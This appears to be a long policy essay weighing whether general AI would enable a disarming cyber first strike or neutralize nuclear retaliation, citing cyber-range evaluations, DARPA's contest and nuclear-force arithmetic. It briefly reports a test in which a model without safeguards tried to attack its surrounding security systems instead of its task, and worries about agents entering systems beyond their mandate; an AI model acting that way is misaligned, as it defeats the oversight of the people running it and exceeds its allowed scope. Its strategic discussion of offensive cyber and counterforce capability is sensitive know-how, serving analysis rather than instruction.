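A win in simulation might still depend on errors in the simulation. Field exercises with real vehicles, jammed radios and tired crews would show how much of the AI's advantage remained under friction. Researchers could also ask the AI for daily forecasts of ongoing wars and compare its accuracy with that of human analysts one day, one week and one month ahead. If the AI were more accurate only for forecasts a few days ahead, its skill would depend on reacting quickly.

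To test whether generality matters, the organizers of a wargame could introduce a weapon that none of the players had seen before and compare how well a general AI and the best specialized planning program adjust. If the general AI adjusted within a few moves and the specialized program failed to, that would be good evidence that superior strategy requires general AI. If both adjusted equally well, a government could get much of the benefit without building AGI.

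## Whether a disarming cyber first strike needs general AI agents

Weisiger doubts that AGI would make breakthroughs on land much easier, but he thinks it could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin in cyberspace. A cyberattack needs no shipyard or ammunition, so factories and terrain limit it less than they limit an army. Researchers can also test today's models on simulated networks. These tests have become much harder since April 2026, and general models have kept passing them, though no test comes close to the task of disarming a country.

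### Espionage, disruption and disarmament

Cyber espionage steals information, a disruptive attack stops something from working for a while, and a disarming attack would leave the victim unable to fight or retaliate. These are easily confused. *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one* (Wright, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wrote that AI models are "now the decisive offensive and defensive tools in cyber space". Even if McGuire is right, a decisive advantage in hacking would not necessarily win a war.

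Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would disarm the victim only in cyberspace, and even this would be difficult. A cyberweapon is a file, so the victim can keep copies on disconnected drives, and its hackers can work from almost any building. The attacker might do better to close every route those hackers have into the attacker's networks, so that the victim could not use the weapons it still had. Mitre's wonder weapon would therefore have to be as good at defending its owner's networks as at breaking into the enemy's.

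To disarm a country's conventional forces, an attacker would also have to disable air defenses, headquarters and supply systems, and keep them disabled until its own forces had won. To prevent nuclear retaliation, it would have to stop every surviving weapon.

### The stages of a strike

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides an intrusion into seven stages, from scouting the target to controlling its network. A spy or a criminal can often stop there, but an armed force would also have to keep its access until the war began, cause the right damage at the right moment, and find out whether the attack had worked. The table is a rough attempt to separate work a specialized tool could do from work that needs planning across several fields.

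| Stage | What a specialized tool could do | Where broader planning would help |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Search code for mistakes much faster than people can | Judging which flaws matter to a military operation |
| Gaining access | Check common products for known weaknesses | Dealing with a system that exists in only one place |
| Moving through unfamiliar networks | Map the machines and their connections | Working out what each machine is for, and changing the plan when a route closes |
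| Staying hidden | Avoid familiar alarms | Predicting what a particular security team will notice |
| Timing the effects | Act at a preset moment | Fitting the attack to troop movements, or calling it off |
| Confirming results | Report whether a machine still responds | Telling a disabled radar from one that its crew has switched off |

Human teams already do all the planning for cyberattacks and use specialized tools for the rest of the work. The claim that a disarming strike needs general AI therefore depends on whether such teams could attack enough targets at once with enough reliability.

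Reliability matters more in a disarming strike than in espionage, because a spy who fails can try again, but the victim will notice a disarming strike as soon as it begins. Suppose the victim has 20 command systems and the attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of disabling each. On average two will survive, and the chance of disabling all 20 is only 12 percent. If the chance against each system is 99 percent, the chance of disabling all 20 rises to 82 percent.

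### DARPA's contest for automated tools

The best evidence for specialized tools comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, organized with a government health research agency. Each team built a system to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinals and seven reached the final in August 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction.

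For the final, the organizers planted 63 flaws in real programs totaling 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinals a year earlier. Some early reports gave lower percentages for the final because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

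These are impressive results for tools with a single job, but the tools relied partly on general-purpose models. The contest's manager, Andrew Carney, said that teams had combined large language models with older methods of analyzing programs. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for their models. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems sent 1.9 million queries to language models, and these queries accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000 total cost. More than three-quarters of the money went to other computing, but that doesn't show how well the systems would have worked without the models.

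The contest also covered only the first stage of an attack. The teams had the source code of every program they examined, which an attacker rarely has for an air-defense network. Because the systems had to repair the flaws they found, the results are at least as encouraging for defenders as for attackers.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies some of the later stages with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from scouting to full control. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it.

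Claude Mythos Preview, a general model from Anthropic, was the first to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an industrial system, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

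Both networks were small, and the models started with access to them. No security team was looking for intruders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The ranges therefore tested how well models move through an unfamiliar network, but not whether they can get in or stay hidden. They also don't show that an attacker needs AI for this work, since 20 full-time experts, at 20 hours per network, could get through about 2,000 such networks in a year.

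On September 1, 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model earns this rating by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

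OpenAI's published evidence mainly supports the first condition. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The second condition is closer to what a disarming strike would require, but OpenAI describes no attack on a whole organization.

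OpenAI was rating its own product, although the rating also obliged it to add safeguards and limit access. An outside test gave more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in challenges on real software and hardware, Astra solved 63 percent of those rated Easy, 30 percent of Medium, 39 percent of Hard and none in the top category, Elite. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that these labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI.

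AISI spent five months building a better-protected range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

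How the models succeeded is the best evidence so far that generality helps. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models worked much as security researchers do. They guessed how to attack a protected service, tested those guesses with experiments, combined findings from different systems, and wrote or fixed software as needed. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. A tool that searches for one kind of flaw could not have worked this way, although a team of human experts could have.

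General-purpose models of this sort do not meet the more demanding definitions of AGI. If agents like these were enough for a disarming strike, a state would need general models but would not have to wait for AGI.

### How far the Zero Energy result goes

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, but this matters little here because a government with its own model would not have to include any. Other conditions matter more. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One of Windows' protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they in effect started inside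 the network.

The simulation was also simpler than a real organization, with no cloud services, employees or forgotten old computers. Some of these omissions made the models' task harder, since forgotten computers and careless employees are often an intruder's best opportunities. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies on their own. But he cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team.

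AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is reasonable for the skills that the range tested, because a bigger budget or a human guide might have made the models more effective. The range did not test whether the models could stay hidden, so the results set no floor for that skill. OpenAI's agents have also succeeded outside simulations, breaking into a real company, Hugging Face, in July.

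Even a perfect record over 12 runs is weak evidence that a disarming strike would succeed. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. At that rate, a strike on 20 networks would have less than a 1 percent chance of taking over all of them on the first attempt. All 12 runs were also on the same network, so they provide little evidence of how often the model would fail on a different one.

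Money would not be the main obstacle. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million, less than half the price of one Patriot missile. Attacking real military networks would cost more, but a government could easily afford a hundred times that amount.

Coordinating the timing of the intrusions is harder. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median run took about 15 hours. If an attacker began thousands of intrusions at the same time, some would finish many hours before others, and the victim would have time to disconnect its remaining systems. The attacker would therefore have to stay unnoticed in the systems it had already entered until it had access to all of them.

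The attacking state would also need agents that never acted on their own initiative before the strike. In a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried 56 percent of the time to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did. A state using thousands of agents would need results like Astra's, because one agent acting too early could expose the whole plan.

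### Access planted years ahead

In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. The hackers had begun long before any general AI model could have done the work. This weakens the claim that a cyber first strike needs general AI, at least for gaining access to some networks and staying hidden in them.

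However, an attacker can lose access if the defender installs a patch, replaces a computer or notices the intruder. Suppose an attacker has a route into each of 20 systems and a 2 percent chance of losing each route in any month.

| Wait between gaining access and striking | Chance that a given route is still open | Chance that all 20 are still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98 percent | 67 percent |
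| 6 months | 89 percent | 9 percent |
| 2 years | 62 percent | About 1 in 16,000 |

After two years, the attacker could expect to have about 12 of its 20 routes left, enough to cause serious disruption but probably not to disarm the defender. It might not know which 12, because checking a route risks revealing it. The true odds could be worse, since a defender who finds one intruder will look for others.

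Fast AI agents could make the greatest difference here. If they could break into all 20 systems within a few weeks, the attacker would not have to hide for years, and most of its routes would still be open when the war began. Human teams might match that speed against a few targets, but probably not against thousands of unfamiliar ones. But the advantage depends on the defender staying slow. If the defender's own AI raised the monthly risk of losing each route from 2 percent to 10 percent, the chance of keeping all 20 for even one month would fall to 12 percent.

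### Air gaps and unfamiliar equipment

Many of the most important military systems are not on the internet. Weisiger argues that an AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap, a physical separation between a computer and any outside network. He concludes that conducting cyberwar better than today's hackers is very different from leaving an enemy defenseless.

His word "reliable" is important, because attackers have crossed air gaps before. Stuxnet reached the computers that controlled Iran's centrifuges even though they had no internet connection, most likely because somebody carried it in on a portable drive. But an operation like that needs an opportunity, and often a person, at each site. Finding 20 such opportunities at once is much harder than finding one when the attacker can wait years for it.

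An air gap also limits the usefulness of a general agent. The largest models run in datacenters and cannot send instructions to a program across the gap or receive data from it, so the program has to be small and carry its instructions with it. General AI could still help design the program, but the program itself would be a narrow system. If the air-gapped network had powerful enough computers, a smaller agent might run on them, though defenders would have a good chance of noticing the extra computation.

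A country can fairly easily air-gap the controls of a missile silo, but it cannot air-gap a sensor network whose purpose is to send targets to ships and aircraft within minutes. The more connected a force is, the more capability it could lose to a cyberattack. Weisiger's argument is therefore stronger for a few critical systems than for a modern military as a whole.

Unfamiliar equipment is another difficulty. Thousands of companies use the same office software, so an attacker can buy a copy and practice. There may be only a few dozen military radars of a given type, with secret manuals and software. General AI has an advantage over specialized tools here because it could reason from related systems instead of needing many examples of the same one. But its guesses would still need testing, and the attacker may have no radar to test them on.

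Even full control of a computer may have uncertain military effects. If an attacker shuts down the software at an ammunition depot, deliveries might stop for a month, or the clerks might switch to paper and lose an afternoon. If the attacker's troops will rely on the disruption, the attacker has to predict how long it will last. A general model with knowledge of both logistics and software would predict this better than a program limited to software, although a human planner with good intelligence about the depot might do just as well.

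### Defenders with the same models

Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws. Two British pilot programs have used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. DARPA's finalists could produce a repair in less than an hour. If defenders can examine their code first, and in secret, they may find many flaws before any attacker does.

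Finding most of the flaws may not be enough to protect a defender. If a military program contains ten flaws and the defender finds each with 86 percent probability, the rate DARPA's finalists achieved together, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one remains. An attacker with the same tools will tend to miss the same flaws, but one with a better model might find them, which makes such a model very valuable.

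How long that advantage lasts depends on how quickly the defender catches up in AI and installs patches. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because open models have been four to six months behind the best ones. If a defender is five months behind in AI and takes another seven months to install a patch across its forces, the attacker can use a flaw for a year.

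The NCSC wants organizations to patch flaws within hours rather than days. An office can realistically do that, but a navy has to test new software before trusting it with a ship's weapons, and the ship may be at sea. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* says older industrial systems are sometimes difficult to patch or unable to run modern protections.

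Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, warned in November 2026 of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that he considers China the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. He said attacks were rising because attackers could now find long-tolerated weaknesses at enormous scale, not because AI had invented new ways to attack. If old weaknesses are the main problem, many attacks would not need the kind of original research that solved Zero Energy. According to the NCSC's annual report, 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. A specialized tool could search for many of these openings.

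### The limited effects of cyberattacks in Ukraine

Russia has had strong reasons to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine, but Weisiger points out that it has never disabled Ukrainian society as a whole, as people once feared cyberattacks could. As the invasion began in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's armed forces used. Western governments blamed Russia. The attack caused real difficulties, but Ukraine found other ways to communicate and kept fighting.

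The war in Ukraine is better evidence about what human hackers could do in 2022 than about what AI agents could do now. Ukraine also had years of practice resisting Russian cyberattacks and much foreign help. But the case shows that an attack can succeed technically, at the most useful moment, and still fail to disarm the victim. A better hacker might have disabled more systems, but it would still have faced an enemy that could repair or do without them.

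Recent attacks with AI have not gone beyond espionage and disruption either. Separate AI-assisted attacks have targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, some of whose online services were down for days afterwards. Booz Allen, a consultancy that advises governments on cyber operations, writes that suspected Chinese hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. None of these attacks was an attempt to disable a country's armed forces in a war, so they cannot show whether such an attempt would succeed.

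### Nuclear command networks

A nuclear command network has to warn leaders of an attack, let them decide what to do, and carry their orders to the people who launch the weapons. A cyberattack could target any of these functions, but preventing retaliation would require more than interrupting the usual connection between a leader and a missile crew.

Nuclear states have prepared for communications failures since the Cold War because a nuclear attack would cause them. They keep several ways to send an order, and some crews have instructions for losing all contact. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A cyberattack that cut off such a submarine's communications would not disarm it, and a long silence might lead its commander to open the letter.

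If a country has four independent ways to send a launch order, and an attacker can block each with 90 percent probability, the order still has a 34 percent chance of getting through. But if all four share a flaw, one successful attack could block them all. Shared software is therefore more dangerous than any single weak connection, and a state that modernizes its command network should avoid using the same components in every part of it.

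Weisiger thinks rational leaders would almost never attempt a disarming strike, since a single surviving weapon could do intolerable damage. An attacker that blocked every order in a simulation could not know that it would do so in war. It could not test the attack on the real network without revealing itself, and it might not learn that the attack had failed until missiles appeared. Even if Weisiger is right, leaders could overestimate what their AI had achieved, especially if it gave them a very precise probability of success.

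An attack could also bring about the nuclear war it was meant to prevent. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems as possible grounds for a nuclear response. Some American satellites carry both nuclear and conventional communications, so an attacker that wanted only to slow a fleet could appear to be preparing a nuclear first strike. Wright worries that a government might misread an ordinary computer failure as the start of an attack and retaliate. An autonomous agent adds to these dangers because it might enter a nuclear system that its owner had not told it about and did not want it to touch.

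If any cyberattack needs general AI, it is probably one on nuclear command. Every country's network is different, the details are secret, and the attacker has to predict what officers will do when their screens go dark. But this is also where success is least likely, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A superintelligence would still need a way into each disconnected system, and it would still have to stop commanders who already had their orders. (Finding and destroying the weapons themselves is a different task.)

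### Tests that would settle the question

Researchers could directly test whether the early stages need general AI by giving the same well-protected network to three attackers: a specialized program, a team of experts who could use such programs, and a general agent. If the experts succeeded as often as the agent but took ten times as long, general AI would save labor but wouldn't be necessary for attacking a small number of targets. If the experts failed where the agent succeeded, the case for needing general AI would be much stronger. DARPA or the teams could also rerun the finalists' systems without their language models to see how many of the 54 flaws they still found.

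AISI plans to improve the isolation of Zero Energy's network and to start models both outside and inside it. This would measure how well models break in separately from how well they move around once inside. Adding a live security team would show how long an agent could stay hidden, which matters more for a planned strike than how quickly it can finish.

Reliability tests would need far more varied networks. To be 95 percent confident that an agent succeeds at least 99 percent of the time, researchers would need about 300 successes in a row, on networks that differed from one another. They could then tell the agent to disable 20 of those networks within the same minute. An agent that did this repeatedly against alert defenders would be much closer to Mitre's wonder weapon than anything AISI has reported.

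The last stages would require real military equipment, some of it air-gapped. Before each exercise, the agent would have to predict which units would stop functioning and for how long. The defending troops would then carry on as best they could with spare radios, paper maps and couriers. If they could still fight after the agent disabled their computers, the attack would count as disruptive rather than disarming.

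## Whether AI could neutralize nuclear retaliation

A cyberattack on nuclear command could delay retaliation, but the weapons would still exist when communications came back. To remove the threat, an attacker would have to destroy the weapons before launch or shoot them down in flight. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make this possible, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it might. Fearon and Weisiger expect nuclear deterrence to survive. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, make the same prediction in their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*

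### Why the strongest claim depends on retaliation

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. In his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares the wars of that time to wrestling matches, whose outcome depended on size, strength and skill. A conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can keep bidding as long as it has nuclear weapons to launch. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this kind of deterrence central to how the two superpowers avoided total war.

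North Korea is the extreme case of a nuclear-armed state deterring much richer adversaries. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about. Even if AGI raised that ratio to 10,000, an invasion would still risk the loss of cities.

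An advantage over a nuclear-armed rival therefore falls short of a strategic monopoly as long as the rival keeps a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. Less ambitious claims don't depend on eliminating that force. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AGI in battle might seize marginal territory or defeat a state without nuclear weapons. Even disarming every rival wouldn't guarantee a monopoly, because, as Weisiger points out, nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons.

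### How reliable a disarming strike has to be

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear targets, including silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, the attacker would need about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each target, or one failure in 2,000.

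| Chance of destroying each target | All 100 destroyed | All 300 destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37 percent | 5 percent |
| 0.999 | 90 percent | 74 percent |
| 0.9995 | 95 percent | 86 percent |
| 0.9999 | 99 percent | 97 percent |

In practice, failures are rarely independent, and this can help either side. If the strikes on 100 targets all rely on one targeting program that works perfectly 99 percent of the time and otherwise fails completely, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying every target and a 1 percent chance of destroying none.

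Now suppose the defender always keeps one weapon where the attacker can't find it, and rotates all 100 through the hiding place. Each weapon still has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, but the attacker has no chance of destroying them all. Britain does something similar by always keeping at least one of its four missile submarines at sea.

The attacker may also fail to account for a shared flaw. An attacker might measure a success rate of 0.9995 in exercises without knowing that the enemy has a new decoy. If there is a 10 percent chance that such a decoy exists and defeats the strike, the chance of complete success falls from 95 to about 86 percent. Exercises against the attacker's own decoys would not reveal the problem. Fearon's warning about the lack of real test data applies here, since nobody can rehearse the strike against the real target.

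Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over whether an attacker needs complete success. Some scholars think anything short of that is pointless, because even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would devastate the United States. Advocates of "damage limitation" see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and American policy has long favored their view. Their standard is much easier to meet. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, there is a 92 percent chance that no more than two survive. But the survivors might be submarines, which Winter-Levy says can each carry as many as 200 warheads, so a leader willing to lose two cities would still have to find nearly every submarine.

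### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic radiation, so navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines. Modern missile submarines are very quiet, and commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they have occasionally collided underwater.

The most plausible use of AI in finding submarines is to combine weak clues from sonar, magnetic detectors, satellite radar and intercepted signals, which is work for specialized models. Suppose a navy divides 30 million square miles of ocean into one-mile squares, and its software wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 10,000 empty squares. Each sweep would produce about 3,000 false alarms, when perhaps ten submarines are at sea. If the software made one error per million squares, it would produce about 30 false alarms, which aircraft and underwater drones might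 be able to check. Better software could therefore help a great deal, but only if the sensors pick up some trace of the submarine.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent argument that sensors could neutralize nuclear retaliation. It proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to spot the faint wakes that moving submarines can leave on the surface. Other satellites would use lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, to find submarines down to 200 meters in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, because even at five knots it could be anywhere in an area of about 45,000 square nautical miles a day after its last sighting.

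The lidar is the most doubtful part. If clear seawater absorbs or scatters 3 percent of the light in each meter, only about five millionths of it would remain after the 400-meter round trip. If the submarine went 50 meters deeper, the returning light would be another 20 times weaker. Wakes are also visible to radar only in certain conditions, and a captain who knew them could slow down or dive.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner makes the broader prediction that better sensors and analysis will locate "even the quietest current nuclear submarines". Better analysis may need only a specialized model, but a sensor that exploits an effect nobody uses today would take original research in physics and engineering, where general AI could matter most. Human scientists developed every previous sensor and could develop this one too, though perhaps decades later than with AI.

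From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says this never made a disarming strike possible. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale goes further and says the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. On either account, the navy did this without general AI, and its advantage shrank when the Soviet Union built quieter submarines and changed how it used them.

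Countries can respond to better tracking in other ways. They can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, sabotage the enemy's sensors, or patrol near home behind sensors of their own. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies cannot follow. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who analyzes such measures and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

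### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. In a crisis, the trucks can move at night or under cloud and then hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud, but not the inside of a tunnel.

Specialized AI could help most with finding the trucks that carry nuclear missiles. The trucks appear in parades, so engineers have pictures of them to train models on, and American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than analysts can review. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search, and therefore bomb, by orders of magnitude.

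The area in which a truck carrying nuclear missiles could be hiding depends on how quickly the attacker can act after sighting it. A truck driving at 40 miles an hour can be 20 miles from its last known position when the attacker's missile arrives half an hour later. If one warhead destroys any truck within two miles, the attacker needs about 100 warheads to cover the circle. If the missile arrives ten minutes after the sighting, the attacker needs about 11. The attacker would need fewer if the truck had to stay on a few roads. If the truck drove at 60 miles an hour, the half-hour case would require 225 warheads instead of 100.

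Pimpale expects precise missiles with small warheads to make a first strike politically easier by cutting deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. But the attacker would have to know exactly where its targets are. If it knows only roughly where a missile truck is, it has to use larger warheads or more of them, which brings back the high death toll.

A surprise attack in peacetime would avoid most of the search, because Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons. The only hidden targets would then be a few submarines at sea. If there were five, a 99 percent chance of destroying each would give a 95 percent chance of destroying all five. This is the strongest version of Pimpale's argument, but the defender can undo much of the advantage by sending more launchers and submarines out on patrol. That costs money and wears out crews, but it requires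 no advanced AI.

Decoys are also cheap. Lalwani cites work by Thomas MacDonald on measures such as covering roads with netting and deploying vehicles that look and behave like launchers. If a country had nine convincing decoys for every real launcher, an attacker that could not tell them apart would need ten times as many warheads.

### Intercepting missiles in flight

Missile defense could make up for an imperfect first strike by stopping the surviving missiles. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, the defense has to detect the launch, track objects moving at up to 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads.

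Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. If the United States fired four at each of 11 missiles, it would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all, provided the interceptors failed independently. To have at least a 95 percent chance of stopping 100 missiles, it would need ten interceptors for each. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors per missile. That would be enough if the interceptors failed independently, but not if they all mistook the same decoy for a warhead.

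Interceptors in orbit could avoid many decoys by hitting a missile in the first few minutes, while its engine is still burning. But because they circle the Earth, most would be too far away at that moment. If one in 100 were close enough, the constellation of about 100,000 that Pimpale proposes would have about 1,000 available, or ten for each of 100 missiles.

He argues that such a system has been impossible mainly because of its cost. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so a country can defeat a missile shield by building more missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the shield would cost less than the missiles needed to defeat it. But that would be a hundredfold cut, and he forecasts only a tenfold cut in the same article. After a tenfold cut, one interceptor would cost as much as one missile, and the shield would need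 several interceptors for each missile.

A first strike would improve these odds. If it destroyed nine-tenths of the enemy's missiles, the enemy would have to spend $10 million on ten missiles to have one left to fire, the same as the cost of ten interceptors at $1 million each. The shield therefore looks more likely to work than it would against a full arsenal, but it is still far from certain to, because the attacker would also have to pay for the first strike and deal with decoys.

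Specialized software could do much of the tracking and some of the sorting of warheads from decoys, but it needs realistic training data. Winter-Levy notes that rivals could corrupt that data by hiding their decoys or running deliberately misleading tests. Pimpale's scenario requires more general AI agents to design and manage the satellites and interceptors cheaply enough to make the project affordable. He does not assume superintelligence, because the technologies already exist. A rich enough state could in principle do the same with human engineers, but the cost would be daunting. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles.

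Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. A superintelligence might find the devices, but finding them is a different problem from stopping missiles, and the state using it could never be sure it had found them all.

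### Whether the defender has time to respond

Countermeasures help only if a country builds them in time. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI produces a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead to build everything a disarming strike requires. Unless the American lead grows far beyond seven months, China would have comparable AI long before the United States finished building. China would also see tens of thousands of new satellites going into orbit.

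Software could give rivals less warning, because they might not know that anything had changed if a better model found launchers or submarines in data that a government already collected. This is the most plausible way for specialized AI to produce a sudden nuclear advantage. The data would still have to contain usable traces of the weapons, and the government would need a separate way to counter each kind of weapon that those traces didn't reveal.

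Pimpale thinks a country with better AI could overcome countermeasures faster than its rival devised them. Aschenbrenner also describes mouse-sized drones that would infiltrate enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces, though he doesn't explain how they would reach a submarine in mid-ocean. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that the attacker has to defeat every countermeasure at the same time, while the defender needs only one that works.

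Heitzenrater and colleagues argue that AI can also help with hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes RAND's Edward Geist's view that AI may improve deception enough for nuclear deterrence to hold. Geist also argues that combining sensor data to find every weapon may be too hard for any computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim. The argument is stronger for nuclear forces than on an ordinary battlefield, because an approximate list of submarine positions is not enough for a disarming strike.

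A larger arsenal is the simplest response, because every extra target makes an attacker less likely to destroy them all. But it costs money and may frighten the other side into building more weapons.

Launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, is cheaper and more dangerous. The country's silos do not have to survive the attack. But missiles from submarines near its coast could arrive in less than ten minutes, while Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess a warning and order a response. A government might respond in time by authorizing commanders in advance to launch or by automating part of the decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that nuclear states have no agreed definitions or rules for keeping a human in the loop.

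False alarms are more dangerous when leaders have less time to decide whether to launch. If the chance of leaders launching because of a false alarm were one in 1,000 each year, the risk over 30 years would be about 3 percent. If shorter deadlines raised the annual chance to one in 100, the 30-year risk would be about 26 percent.

### Acting on a mistaken belief

A state could start a nuclear war because it wrongly thought its weapons were vulnerable. Karl Mueller, like Mitre, stresses in the RAND and Perry World House collection that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a government that thought a rival was about to neutralize its deterrent might feel an "imperative to strike first". Fearon considers a premeditated attack unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

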